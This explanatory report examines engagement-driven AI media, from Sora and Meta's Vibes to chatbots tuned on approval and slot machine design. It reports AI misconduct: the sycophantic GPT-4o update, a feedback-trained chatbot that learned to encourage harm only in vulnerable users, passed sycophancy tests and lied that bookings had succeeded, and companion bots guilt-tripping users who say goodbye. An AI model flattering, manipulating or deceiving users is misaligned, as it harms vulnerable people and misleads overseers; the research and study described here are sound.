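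Altman has given a second reason, though for the slightly different decision not to move Sora into ChatGPT. iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026) quotes him as saying "It's all about compute", but also reports him saying that OpenAI had considered the move and that it would have created "a series of incentives" and pushed the company into decisions it didn't want to make. Business Today's *I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026) reports that the worry was addictive behaviour of the kind seen on social media.

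In July 2026 Altman said he had felt that pull himself. While OpenAI was building Sora, he made himself use TikTok to learn how it worked, became "addicted" in his own word, and once spent three hours of a Saturday scrolling. He then deleted the app. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) adds in its headline that OpenAI "killed Sora for the same reason", but its summary attributes the decision to the cost of computing. The story is a good example of a self-control problem, but it concerns TikTok, which ranks other people's videos, and Altman has told no such story about Sora's feed.

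The concern about addiction may well be sincere, but it seems to have been a stronger reason to drop the ChatGPT version than to close the app. Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI first planned to keep selling video generation through ChatGPT, then dropped that too. The closure may not be permanent, since The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company intends to bring it back.

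### Vibes, and what Meta has said about Instagram

In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) describes opening the Meta AI app in October 2025 and landing directly in an endless video feed. The clip on screen showed a mouse in a blue suit breakdancing to "Party Rock Anthem". It had 1,000 likes and 12 comments, most of which made no sense. The next clips showed a tidal wave, a waving cat, and Jesus handing out fish.

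Moore and Moore report that the Meta AI app had 4.2 million daily and 26.6 million monthly users in mid-December 2025, with most of the growth outside the United States. These figures include people who opened the app to use its chatbot, so they don't measure how many people watched Vibes or for how long.

Meta's main business is still ranking posts on Instagram and Facebook. According to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*, the company told investors in July 2026 that its largest update yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised Instagram sessions by 15 basis points (0.15%). The figure doesn't measure how long sessions lasted, though TechSpot presents it as part of a sharp increase in time spent. Meta also said that more than half of the recommended content was less than a day old, over twice the share of a year earlier, and that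 it had begun using its Muse language models to classify posts by topic and tone.

All of this is about choosing and sorting content. Zuckerberg went further, also in July 2026, and forecast a nearly infinite supply of personalized content on Instagram. His forecast leaves open how the content would be made. Millions of people using generative tools could supply something close to it if a good ranking system sorted their output, with no change to the generators. Or Meta could generate clips from each user's profile, as Kuaishou does with ads.

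AdLlama, which writes ad text, is the Meta generator known to have been trained on engagement. Meta has not said that it trains the generator behind Vibes, or any other video generator, on clicks, likes or watch time. It has the data to do so, but ordinary generators and a ranking system could easily produce a feed like the one Dorn describes.

### How a serial drama learns from its audience

In 2026, people used video generators to make serial dramas for TikTok in short episodes. Makers can see how one episode performed before making the next, and adjust the story accordingly. If an episode with a betrayal draws many viewers, they add more betrayals, and if the comments are all about a minor character, they give that character a bigger part.

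When video is cheap to generate, a maker can try many opening episodes and keep the most popular, whereas a maker who had to hire actors for each attempt might stop at one. The number of attempts can greatly affect how appealing the chosen episode is. Suppose a maker posts several different openings, continues whichever gets the most views, and drops the others, and that differences in views are half due to appeal and half due to luck. With five openings, the winner's appeal will be at about the 79th percentile of all the openings the maker could have posted. With 20 it will be at about the 91st, and with 100 at about the 96th.

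The gains from trying more openings shrink quickly, but the maker can start again from the winner. A second batch of variations on it will include some that appeal more than anything in the first, and the maker can repeat the process. This resembles reinforcement learning, except that the maker uses the lessons to write the next set of instructions, while the generator's weights stay the same.

Television writers have long adjusted their plots to the ratings, and serials relied on cliffhangers well before television. A cliffhanger brings people back whether or not they enjoyed the episode, which makes it a fairly pure case of what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Generators mainly make it faster and cheaper to adjust plots to the audience's response. This can lead to compulsive use even if nobody intends it or knows why one ending did better than another.

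### How much AI video TikTok shows to a new user

*Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of an audit that the video-editing company Kapwing published in June 2026. Kapwing found that 59% of the videos TikTok showed to a new account were AI slop, about three times the rate it found on YouTube Shorts. Kapwing counted a video as slop if it had obviously AI-generated visuals, or if it was a low-quality compilation with a clearly AI-generated script and voiceover.

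Kapwing's audit analysed 10,742 TikTok videos in 20 popular categories. Separately, Kapwing created one account and classified the first 500 videos in that account's main feed, of which 294 (59%) were slop. The share in the larger sample must have been lower, because the category with the most slop, children's content, was at 57%.

The 500 videos weren't independent draws, because TikTok adjusts a feed to what the account has just watched, so an early run of AI clips could lead to more of them. The usual margin of error for a sample this size, about four percentage points either way, therefore doesn't apply. Only repeating the exercise with many accounts would show how much the result varies. The classification is also a matter of judgement. It misses AI video good enough to pass as filmed, and it counts poor quality and AI generation together, so the figure doesn't measure either one alone.

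Kapwing also has a commercial interest, because it sells tools to people who make videos and a striking number about TikTok is good publicity. This doesn't justify dismissing the count, but it makes it more important that someone else repeat it.

Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that viewers prefer slop. If 59% of new uploads were slop, a feed that picked videos at random would show the same share. The new account did see more slop than Kapwing found in any of the 20 categories, so TikTok's ranking may favour it, at least until TikTok has data on the viewer. But the two samples may also have differed in other ways. An established user's feed could look quite different, and slop's share of the videos shown may differ from its share of viewing time.

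### Labels, controls and demotion

By August 2026 most large platforms had announced some limit on AI content. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, lists many of them, and they act at different points:

- **Labels:** TikTok expanded its labelling of AI content and its user education. Sora had put a visible watermark on every video at launch, along with hidden data identifying its origin, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).
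- **User controls:** Pinterest added a setting to reduce AI content in a user's feed.
- **Demotion:** Snapchat said it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed.
- **Payment:** YouTube restricted earnings from AI-generated copies of other people's work, and X did the same for AI-generated deepfakes.

A label doesn't change how videos are ranked, so it helps only if viewers act on it, and someone scrolling on impulse may not. A setting reaches only the people who look for it. Demotion changes what everyone sees without any effort on their part, and payment rules weaken producers' incentive to iterate. Snapchat's measure therefore looks the strongest for viewers, if it can reliably identify wholly AI-generated videos.

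Hutchinson lists only what the platforms announced, which is not evidence of an effect. When YouTube earlier demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first but had recovered by three months. It is unknown whether AI video would follow the same pattern. Snapchat could find out by exempting a random group of users for several months, then comparing them with other users on how often they returned and how they felt about the time they had spent.

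Hutchinson concludes that platforms "overestimated audience enthusiasm for AI options". This is compatible with the Kapwing figure, though it seems to conflict with it, because people can watch what a feed shows them and still wish it showed something else.

### Did generated video fail, or only Sora?

Sora was free, heavily publicized and easy to use, but most of its users left within a month. Perhaps a feed of only generated video doesn't keep people once the novelty is gone. Moore writes that "no one has yet cracked" the combination of AI and social media. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, written in the app's first weeks, Sora's fans say that the real attraction was making clips, and that they spent a surprising amount of time doing it. Stratechery's writer, who makes things for a living, preferred watching Vibes, but found that almost everyone else felt differently.

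But people do watch generated video elsewhere. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) points out that AI clips drew viewers on TikTok and Instagram, and Moore notes that people kept making videos with Sora and posting them on other platforms. People who already watch AI clips among other videos, in an app their friends use, have little reason to open a second app for them. This evidence suggests that the separate feed was a bigger weakness than the clips.

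Another explanation is that Sora cost too much and that OpenAI never trained it to hold attention. The cost explains why OpenAI closed the app, but not why users had already left. The lack of such training could partly explain why they left. OpenAI had said it would not make time spent a goal, and 13 minutes a day is roughly what one might expect if the company kept that promise.

The retention figure is harder to explain this way. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed that was valuable but not moreish would have short sessions and loyal users. Sora had short sessions but few loyal users, which suggests most people did not find it worth returning to. But the model leaves out habit, and a company that trained its feed to increase return visits might have made watching it a habit.

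None of the figures for Sora, Vibes or TikTok comes from a controlled comparison of AI-made and human-made video. Sora and TikTok differ in users, catalogue, ranking system and age, so the gap between 13 and 90 minutes doesn't isolate the effect of AI generation. Kuaishou's live tests compared generated ads with existing ones, but measured clicks and revenue, not time spent watching.

A better test would keep the app and ranking system the same and randomly vary the share of generated clips in each user's feed. For half of those users, the generator could also be trained on watch time, to measure how much that training adds. OpenAI would have had to collect the viewing data for this training from scratch. Sacra notes that ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou each own both a leading video model and a large video platform, with records of how people respond to enormous numbers of new clips every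 day.

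## Chatbots tuned for longer conversations and approval

Chatbot replies are also generated media, and companies collect engagement data from how users respond to them: writing back, asking for a different reply, pressing a thumbs-up button or leaving. Companies were using these responses to choose replies and train chatbots more than two years before Sora and Vibes appeared. Researchers have studied compulsive use more closely in chatbots than in any other generative product.

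### Chai's reward for longer conversations

On the app Chai, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging. Its developers took an open language model with 6 billion parameters and trained it on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model on millions of past replies and what users did after each one, much as Meta later trained AdLlama's reward model on clicks.

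They tried several definitions of a good reply. One counted a reply as good if the user sent at least two more messages, and another if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply. They also tried star ratings, but users gave 84% of rated replies the top score, and a reward model that predicted top scores barely changed conversation length.

At each turn, Chai's chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. Chai did this without changing the chatbot's weights. Drafting 16 replies made conversations about 14% longer than drafting four, but it took four times as much computing, and an extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

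In A/B tests that usually ran for twelve hours, one reward model lengthened the average conversation by 51%. A small change in each reply can produce an increase of that size. If users answer each reply with probability 0.95, the average conversation has 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 user messages. Raising the probability to 0.967 brings the average to about 30. Someone reading the replies one at a time would probably notice nothing unusual.

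Chai also ran a 30-day test on new users, comparing three reward models with no reward model at all:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way. The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back twice as many extra users. Chai usually ran 30-day tests only on reward models that beat the previous record for conversation length, so it might easily have discarded the version that avoided rejected replies.

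Part of the retention gain therefore seems to come from better replies, which is the benign explanation for higher engagement. But people can return every day to something they wish they had given up. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves, and did not ask users whether they wished they had stopped.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed its model's weights by training on users' approval instead of conversation length. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

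OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

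A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose training adds two scores:

- reward = main score + w × approval

A frank answer has a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.7 and 0.8. If the weight on approval, w, is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.86. If w is 0.5, the flattering one wins by 1.10 to 1.05. The ranking of these same two answers reverses at w = 1/3. Measuring approval can still be sensible, since a thumbs-down often means the answer was wrong.

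Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests. The results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, so this one partly measured what training had just increased. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

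The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even if the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and consider a trial phase for volunteers. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of that data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

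### Training that singles out a few users

The April update flattered so many people that the problem was noticed within days. A model that treated most people well and exploited only a few would be harder to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training on user feedback could produce such a model.

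The chatbot was a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and another language model played the users. In each round, the simulated users gave the chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved replies more likely. In one setting, the users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged the behaviour.

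Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The incentive to do this is small but consistent. If each approval is worth 1 and each disapproval −1, a chatbot that always gives sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, one that always encourages harm averages −0.96, and one that gives each group the response it approves of averages 1. The result held even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible, so the chatbot could learn from other cues.

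This chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data did little to change its behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the training material. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations worked better but sometimes had side effects. In another setting, for example, the chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With filtering, it stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

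Williams and colleagues decided how their simulated users would react, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. It also used conversations of only one or two turns. Training on up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour noticeably worse. Still, a company that checks only average satisfaction could miss this kind of harm.

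### What four weeks of conversation does to people

In a 2025 trial, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

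People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less social contact, even after the analysis adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time, so the result doesn't establish that the extra time caused these outcomes. A person whose month is going badly may turn to a chatbot more often.

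The comparison between voice and text comes closer to showing cause. At the same level of daily use, people assigned to either voice ended slightly less lonely and dependent than those who typed. The largest difference was 0.11 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. But the voices also made people talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 by text. If a voice harms people by keeping them talking, adjusting for daily use leaves some of that harm out of the result. The advantages of the voices also faded among heavier users.

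Loneliness fell slightly on average over the month, and so did contact with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out the season or holidays as the reason. The trial also provides little evidence about severe cases, because the average score for problematic use after the first week was 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale, and 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

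In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots with different personalities. They found a direction in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, such as by using humour, simulating emotion and making claims about its own life. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction, they made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics.

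In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People with a warm version felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they became more interested in having an AI companion in future. This pattern resembles the growth of wanting without liking that Robinson and Berridge describe. The warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People found a moderately warm version most appealing and were put off by the most intense one.

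Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants grew sadder over the month about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. That share is hard to interpret, because about a quarter would do so if both ratings changed at random. The difference between versions is better evidence, with about one more person showing this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

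This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. It is weaker evidence about compulsive use, because the study set how long and how often participants talked to the chatbot. The findings also show that a company comparing the versions in a short test would overestimate how much people would like the warm ones a month later.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

At the end of that study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. People also say goodbye on ordinary apps, which clearly signals to the company that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond to these goodbyes.

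They tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell from a prepared list. Two of the researchers classified the replies, looking for tactics such as guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or a character grabbing the user's arm. The rates varied widely:

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
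| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast supports the view that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. They may be right, but the audit can't show whether someone designed the replies, training on engagement produced them, or the chatbots picked them up from romantic fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it had published a method for making conversations longer.

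An experiment then tested whether the tactics work. After chatting with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Those who received a polite goodbye stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When Jessie claimed to have one more thing to say, people stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. When it claimed to exist only for the user, they stayed 42 seconds.

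Participants were randomly assigned to the replies, so the replies clearly caused the extra time. Curiosity explained it when Jessie hinted at having more to say, while with the other tactics many people wrote back out of annoyance or politeness. Enjoyment did not explain it. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave, so on a very small scale they were using the chatbot against their own wishes. But the participants were paid, didn't know Jessie, and said goodbye when a pop-up told them to, and staying an extra minute is very different from losing control of one's use over months.

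The tactics also carry a risk for companies. In a later experiment, they made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, especially when the replies were needy or coercive. The teasing reply kept people chatting longest, and only 4% of those who wrote back reacted badly to it. A company that tested all these tactics on its users would probably keep the teasing reply.

### Is it addiction?

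Some users do describe losing control. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments on Reddit in which people said they had been addicted to a chatbot. They sorted the cases where the type was clear into three groups:

- **Escapist roleplay (125 cases):** People become absorbed in stories and characters that they create with the chatbot. Some already had a habit of excessive daydreaming.
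- **Pseudosocial companion (86 cases):** People treat the chatbot as a friend or partner and put it ahead of human relationships. Loneliness is common.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole (13 cases):** People can't stop asking questions, often telling themselves that they are being productive.

Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation and 32% described conflict with work, study or other parts of life. In 23%, people had tried to cut down and failed, including one person who kept deleting and reinstalling the app.

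Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so their sample excluded people who use chatbots happily. It therefore can't be used to estimate how common the problem is or to establish what caused it. The accounts still suggest what researchers should look for in a trial. For instance, most studies concentrate on companionship, but the largest group in this sample was hooked on storytelling.

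Shen and colleagues cite critics of the addiction label who see too little evidence that chatbot use seriously disrupts people's lives. The label can also make ordinary attachment, such as missing a friend, look like a disease. The questionnaire in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) puts turning to the companion for comfort, which is part of any close friendship, under the same heading as spending more time with it than intended, which is a self-control problem.

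The objection applies to some of the trial evidence. Sadness at parting doesn't by itself mean anything is wrong, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that healthy relationships also become less exciting as they deepen. They were more concerned that participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. The objection applies less well to the person who keeps reinstalling the app, because that person has a problem whatever a clinician would call it.

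Companions may also help some people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to a companion eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard. One Reddit user in Shen's sample credited a chatbot with helping them work through trauma and seek medical care. Kirk's null result is compatible with these benefits because it comes from comparing warm chatbots with cold ones in a sample of the general population. Companions could still help isolated people who have nobody else to talk to. The same person could benefit from the first half hour of an evening's conversation but regret continuing for much longer.

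### Reminders, age limits and Character.AI

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. That interval is long compared with use in Fang's trial, where the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, although people on companion apps may talk for much longer. A reminder also leaves the decision to someone who may already be struggling to stop, unlike a binding limit, which the user cannot lift during use.

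The state went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child-protection bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), one of the bills, SB 1119, makes companies either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A company can no longer avoid its duties by not knowing its users' ages. If checking ages proves expensive or unpopular, some adults may get the protections too.

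In late 2025, after families sued over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Such a ban certainly reduces teenagers' use of that app, but some may move to other chatbots. One Reddit user in Shen's sample, frustrated by Character.AI's filter on sexual content, looked for a chatbot without one and became hooked on it. To find out whether an age limit reduces compulsive use, researchers would need to track teenagers' chatbot use across apps.

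Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and says the company also blamed high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) notes the families' lawsuits. Because so many causes were involved, the failure is poor evidence that protecting minors ruins a companion business, or that lawsuits alone can close one. At the time of filing, the company planned to auction its assets, with a $20 million opening bid from Disney. It said it would wind the platform down if no bid allowed the service to continue.

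Technical researchers have paid little attention to designs that make it easier to stop using a chatbot. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to mental health or thinking skills. They argue that developers should build chatbots that encourage people to disengage, and that regulation will be necessary because companies have no financial reason to do so.

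Randomized experiments already support two changes of this kind. In De Freitas's experiment, people who received a plain goodbye left sooner than those who received any of the manipulative replies. In Kirk's trial, people became less attached to chatbots that were less relationship-seeking, with no measurable harm to their wellbeing. They rated the colder versions just as helpful as the warm ones, and found them more engaging as the month went on.

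## How slot machines were designed to prolong play

Slot machine makers have had much longer to refine their products than developers of companion chatbots, who have had only a few years to find ways of delaying a user's goodbye. The slot machine makers' patents, design documents and testimony to regulators are now public. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did field research in Las Vegas for 15 years. Her book *Addiction by Design* (2012) describes a trade panel where industry representatives said that players wanted "time on device", which an app company would call session length, and that newer machines were better at providing it.

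Until the mid-1980s, casinos put slot machines in hallways and near elevators, mainly to occupy the companions of people playing cards or dice. By the late 1990s, the machines earned twice as much as all the table games combined. Software made much of this growth possible by letting designers adjust the odds, the display, the size of bets and the speed of play separately.

### Reels that no longer show the odds

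On a mechanical slot machine, the reels determine the result. Three reels with 22 stops each have 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 possible outcomes, so the jackpot must come up at least once in every 10,648 plays on average. Software removed this limit (Harrigan, 2007, *Slot Machines*). In a design Inge Telnaes patented in 1984, a computer picks a random number to determine the result, and the reels only display it. Telnaes wrote that designers could now build a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

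Virtual reel mapping gives the computer a longer list of stops than the physical reel has. In one game, 64 virtual stops correspond to 22 physical ones. The double seven, a high-paying symbol, occupies 2 of the 22 physical stops, so someone watching the reel would put its chances at about 9%. But only 2 of the 64 virtual stops lead to it, so its true chance is about 3%. If all three reels worked this way, the chance of three double sevens would appear to be 1 in 1,331 but would actually be 1 in 32,768.

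Nevada's regulators approved virtual reels in 1983, after hearing objections from rival manufacturers. Bally warned that players would be "visually misled", and a lawyer for IGT said that showing extra jackpot symbols near the winning line would be "false advertising". Both companies added that they would want to sell such machines if the state allowed them. The main argument in favour was that virtual reels permit larger jackpots. However, Harrigan found that none of four later games paid a jackpot of more than 1,000 credits on a one-coin bet, an amount that a machine with 10,648 outcomes could easily offer.

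### Near misses

A near miss is a losing result that looks almost like a win. Virtual reels make near misses easy to produce, because a designer can assign many virtual stops to the blanks on either side of a jackpot symbol. On one 72-stop reel, the jackpot symbol has one stop and the blanks above and below it have five each, so the symbol lands just above or below the winning line ten times as often as on it. Harrigan calls this "clustering". In 1989 Nevada ruled against a manufacturer whose software first determined that a player had lost and then selected a near miss to display, but the ruling did not prohibit clustering.

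Video machines can produce near misses without virtual reels. Harrigan and Dixon, in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, used freedom of information requests to obtain the design documents for four games in Ontario. In one of them, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a player enters a bonus round by getting lobsters on the first three reels. The designers put two lobsters on the first reel, five on the second and six on the third, so players often see lobsters on the later reels without entering the bonus round.

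Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) ran the best-known experiment on near misses, published as *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*. Forty volunteers played a simplified machine with two reels of six pictures each. Either the volunteer or the computer chose a picture on the left reel, and the volunteer won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same picture. Volunteers won in a sixth of rounds, and in another third the right reel stopped one position away from the matching picture.

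When volunteers had chosen the picture themselves, near misses felt less pleasant than other losses but made them want to keep playing more. The effect came mostly from rounds in which the winning picture stopped just past the line. When the computer had chosen, near misses did not make volunteers want to play more. Clark and colleagues suggest that people take a near miss as a sign that their skill is improving, as it would be in target practice. In brain scans of another 15 volunteers, near misses activated some of the same areas as wins.

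The evidence that near misses prolong play is much weaker than the evidence that they make people want to continue. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) review the experiments that measured whether people played longer. In one frequently cited study, people who had seen near misses in 30% of rounds played about 10 more rounds after the machine stopped paying out, compared with 6 or 7 for those who had seen them in 15% or 45%. The results varied so much within each group that a few persistent players could have produced the difference. Another team tried to replicate the study in three experiments and found an effect of near-miss frequency in only one, where the most effective frequency was 66%.

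A second well-known study had a different flaw. Every win in its first phase came right after a near miss, and the chance of winning the round after a near miss was 75%. Players therefore had good reason to continue after a near miss, whereas on a real machine a near miss doesn't predict the next result.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test with 178 participants. After 300 rounds, they replaced all wins with near misses for some participants and with losses that looked less like wins for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they continued, and a similar test with pigeons also found no significant difference. These null results aren't decisive either, because this kind of test may be unable to detect the effect. In a further experiment, even a signal that pigeons had clearly learned to associate with food did not make them persist once the food stopped.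 Despite these problems, *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, a simulation study, presents the 30% finding as established.

### Many small bets and disguised losses

A modern video machine lets players bet on many lines at once, running straight or zigzagging across the screen. Each line is a separate small bet on the same spin. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010), in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, calculated what happens on all 259 million possible spins of Lobstermania:

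| Lines played | Wins | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

A loss disguised as a win pays less than the stake, but the machine still plays winning sounds and highlights the symbols. Suppose a player bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, with each credit worth 5 cents:

- stake = 15 × 5 = 75 credits, or $3.75
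- payout = 25 credits, or $1.25
- net loss = 50 credits, or $2.50

If the payout came from a single line, that line returned five times the amount bet on it, and the machine presents the result as a win of that size, even though the player lost the bets on the other 14 lines.

Spreading a bet across several lines also makes payouts more frequent without raising the stake. Betting five credits on one line produces a payout on about 5% of spins, while betting one credit on each of five lines produces one on about 18%. A third of the payouts on five lines are smaller than the five credits bet, so the player still loses money on those spins.

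Dixon and colleagues recruited 46 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year and gave each $200 to play on a real Lobstermania machine, always betting on all 15 lines. In the 40 students with usable recordings, sweat on the fingers, a sign of arousal, increased by similar amounts after wins and disguised losses, and by less after ordinary losses. Heart rate slowed noticeably only after real wins, so the students' responses to wins and disguised losses were not identical. One limitation is that the students were not risking their own money.

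Disguised losses also seem to affect what players remember. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013), 96 gamblers played two blocks of 200 spins on a simulator, one with sound and one without. Each block had 28 wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 ordinary losses. On average, players estimated that they had won more than they bet 33 times without sound and 36 times with it. Most preferred the version with sound. The error is modest, since players who counted every disguised loss as a win would have answered 56.

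People might overestimate wins on any machine, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the disguised losses were responsible. Changing the sound that follows these losses gives better evidence. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, measured how long players paused before the next spin, which differs between wins and losses. When disguised losses came with a negative sound, players' pauses became more like those after ordinary losses. Under some conditions, players also gave lower estimates of how often they had won.

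### Speed, credits and how long the money lasts

Slot machine players can start a new game almost immediately, while roulette players have to wait for the wheel. Harrigan and Dixon timed the games and found that reel machines allowed about 600 spins an hour and video machines about 1,200. On the video machines, players could also press a button to stop the reels early, which halved the time per spin. A stop button also gives players a feeling of control, though it doesn't let them improve their odds.

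Fast play turns small bets into large losses. One version of Lobstermania pays back 92.5% of the money bet, so someone betting 75 cents loses an average of 5.6 cents per spin. At 1,200 spins an hour, the average loss is $67.50 an hour, or $337.50 at the maximum bet of $3.75.

The operator can also choose how long a player's money lasts. Ontario approved versions of Lobstermania that look the same but pay back between 85% and 96.2% of the money bet. A player with $10 who bets $1 a spin can expect about 67 spins at 85% and 263 at 96.2%. A machine designed for time on device therefore need not take money quickly.

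Experiments on speed have had mixed results. The review *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* describes one in which players found faster machines more exciting, preferred them and played more games on them, but did not spend significantly more. Problem gamblers responded much like everyone else, although one of the experiments included only ten of them. *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal* cites other work in which problem gamblers normally played for longer than other people, but not when they had to wait five seconds between bets. The pause may have given them time to think, or just made the game less fun.

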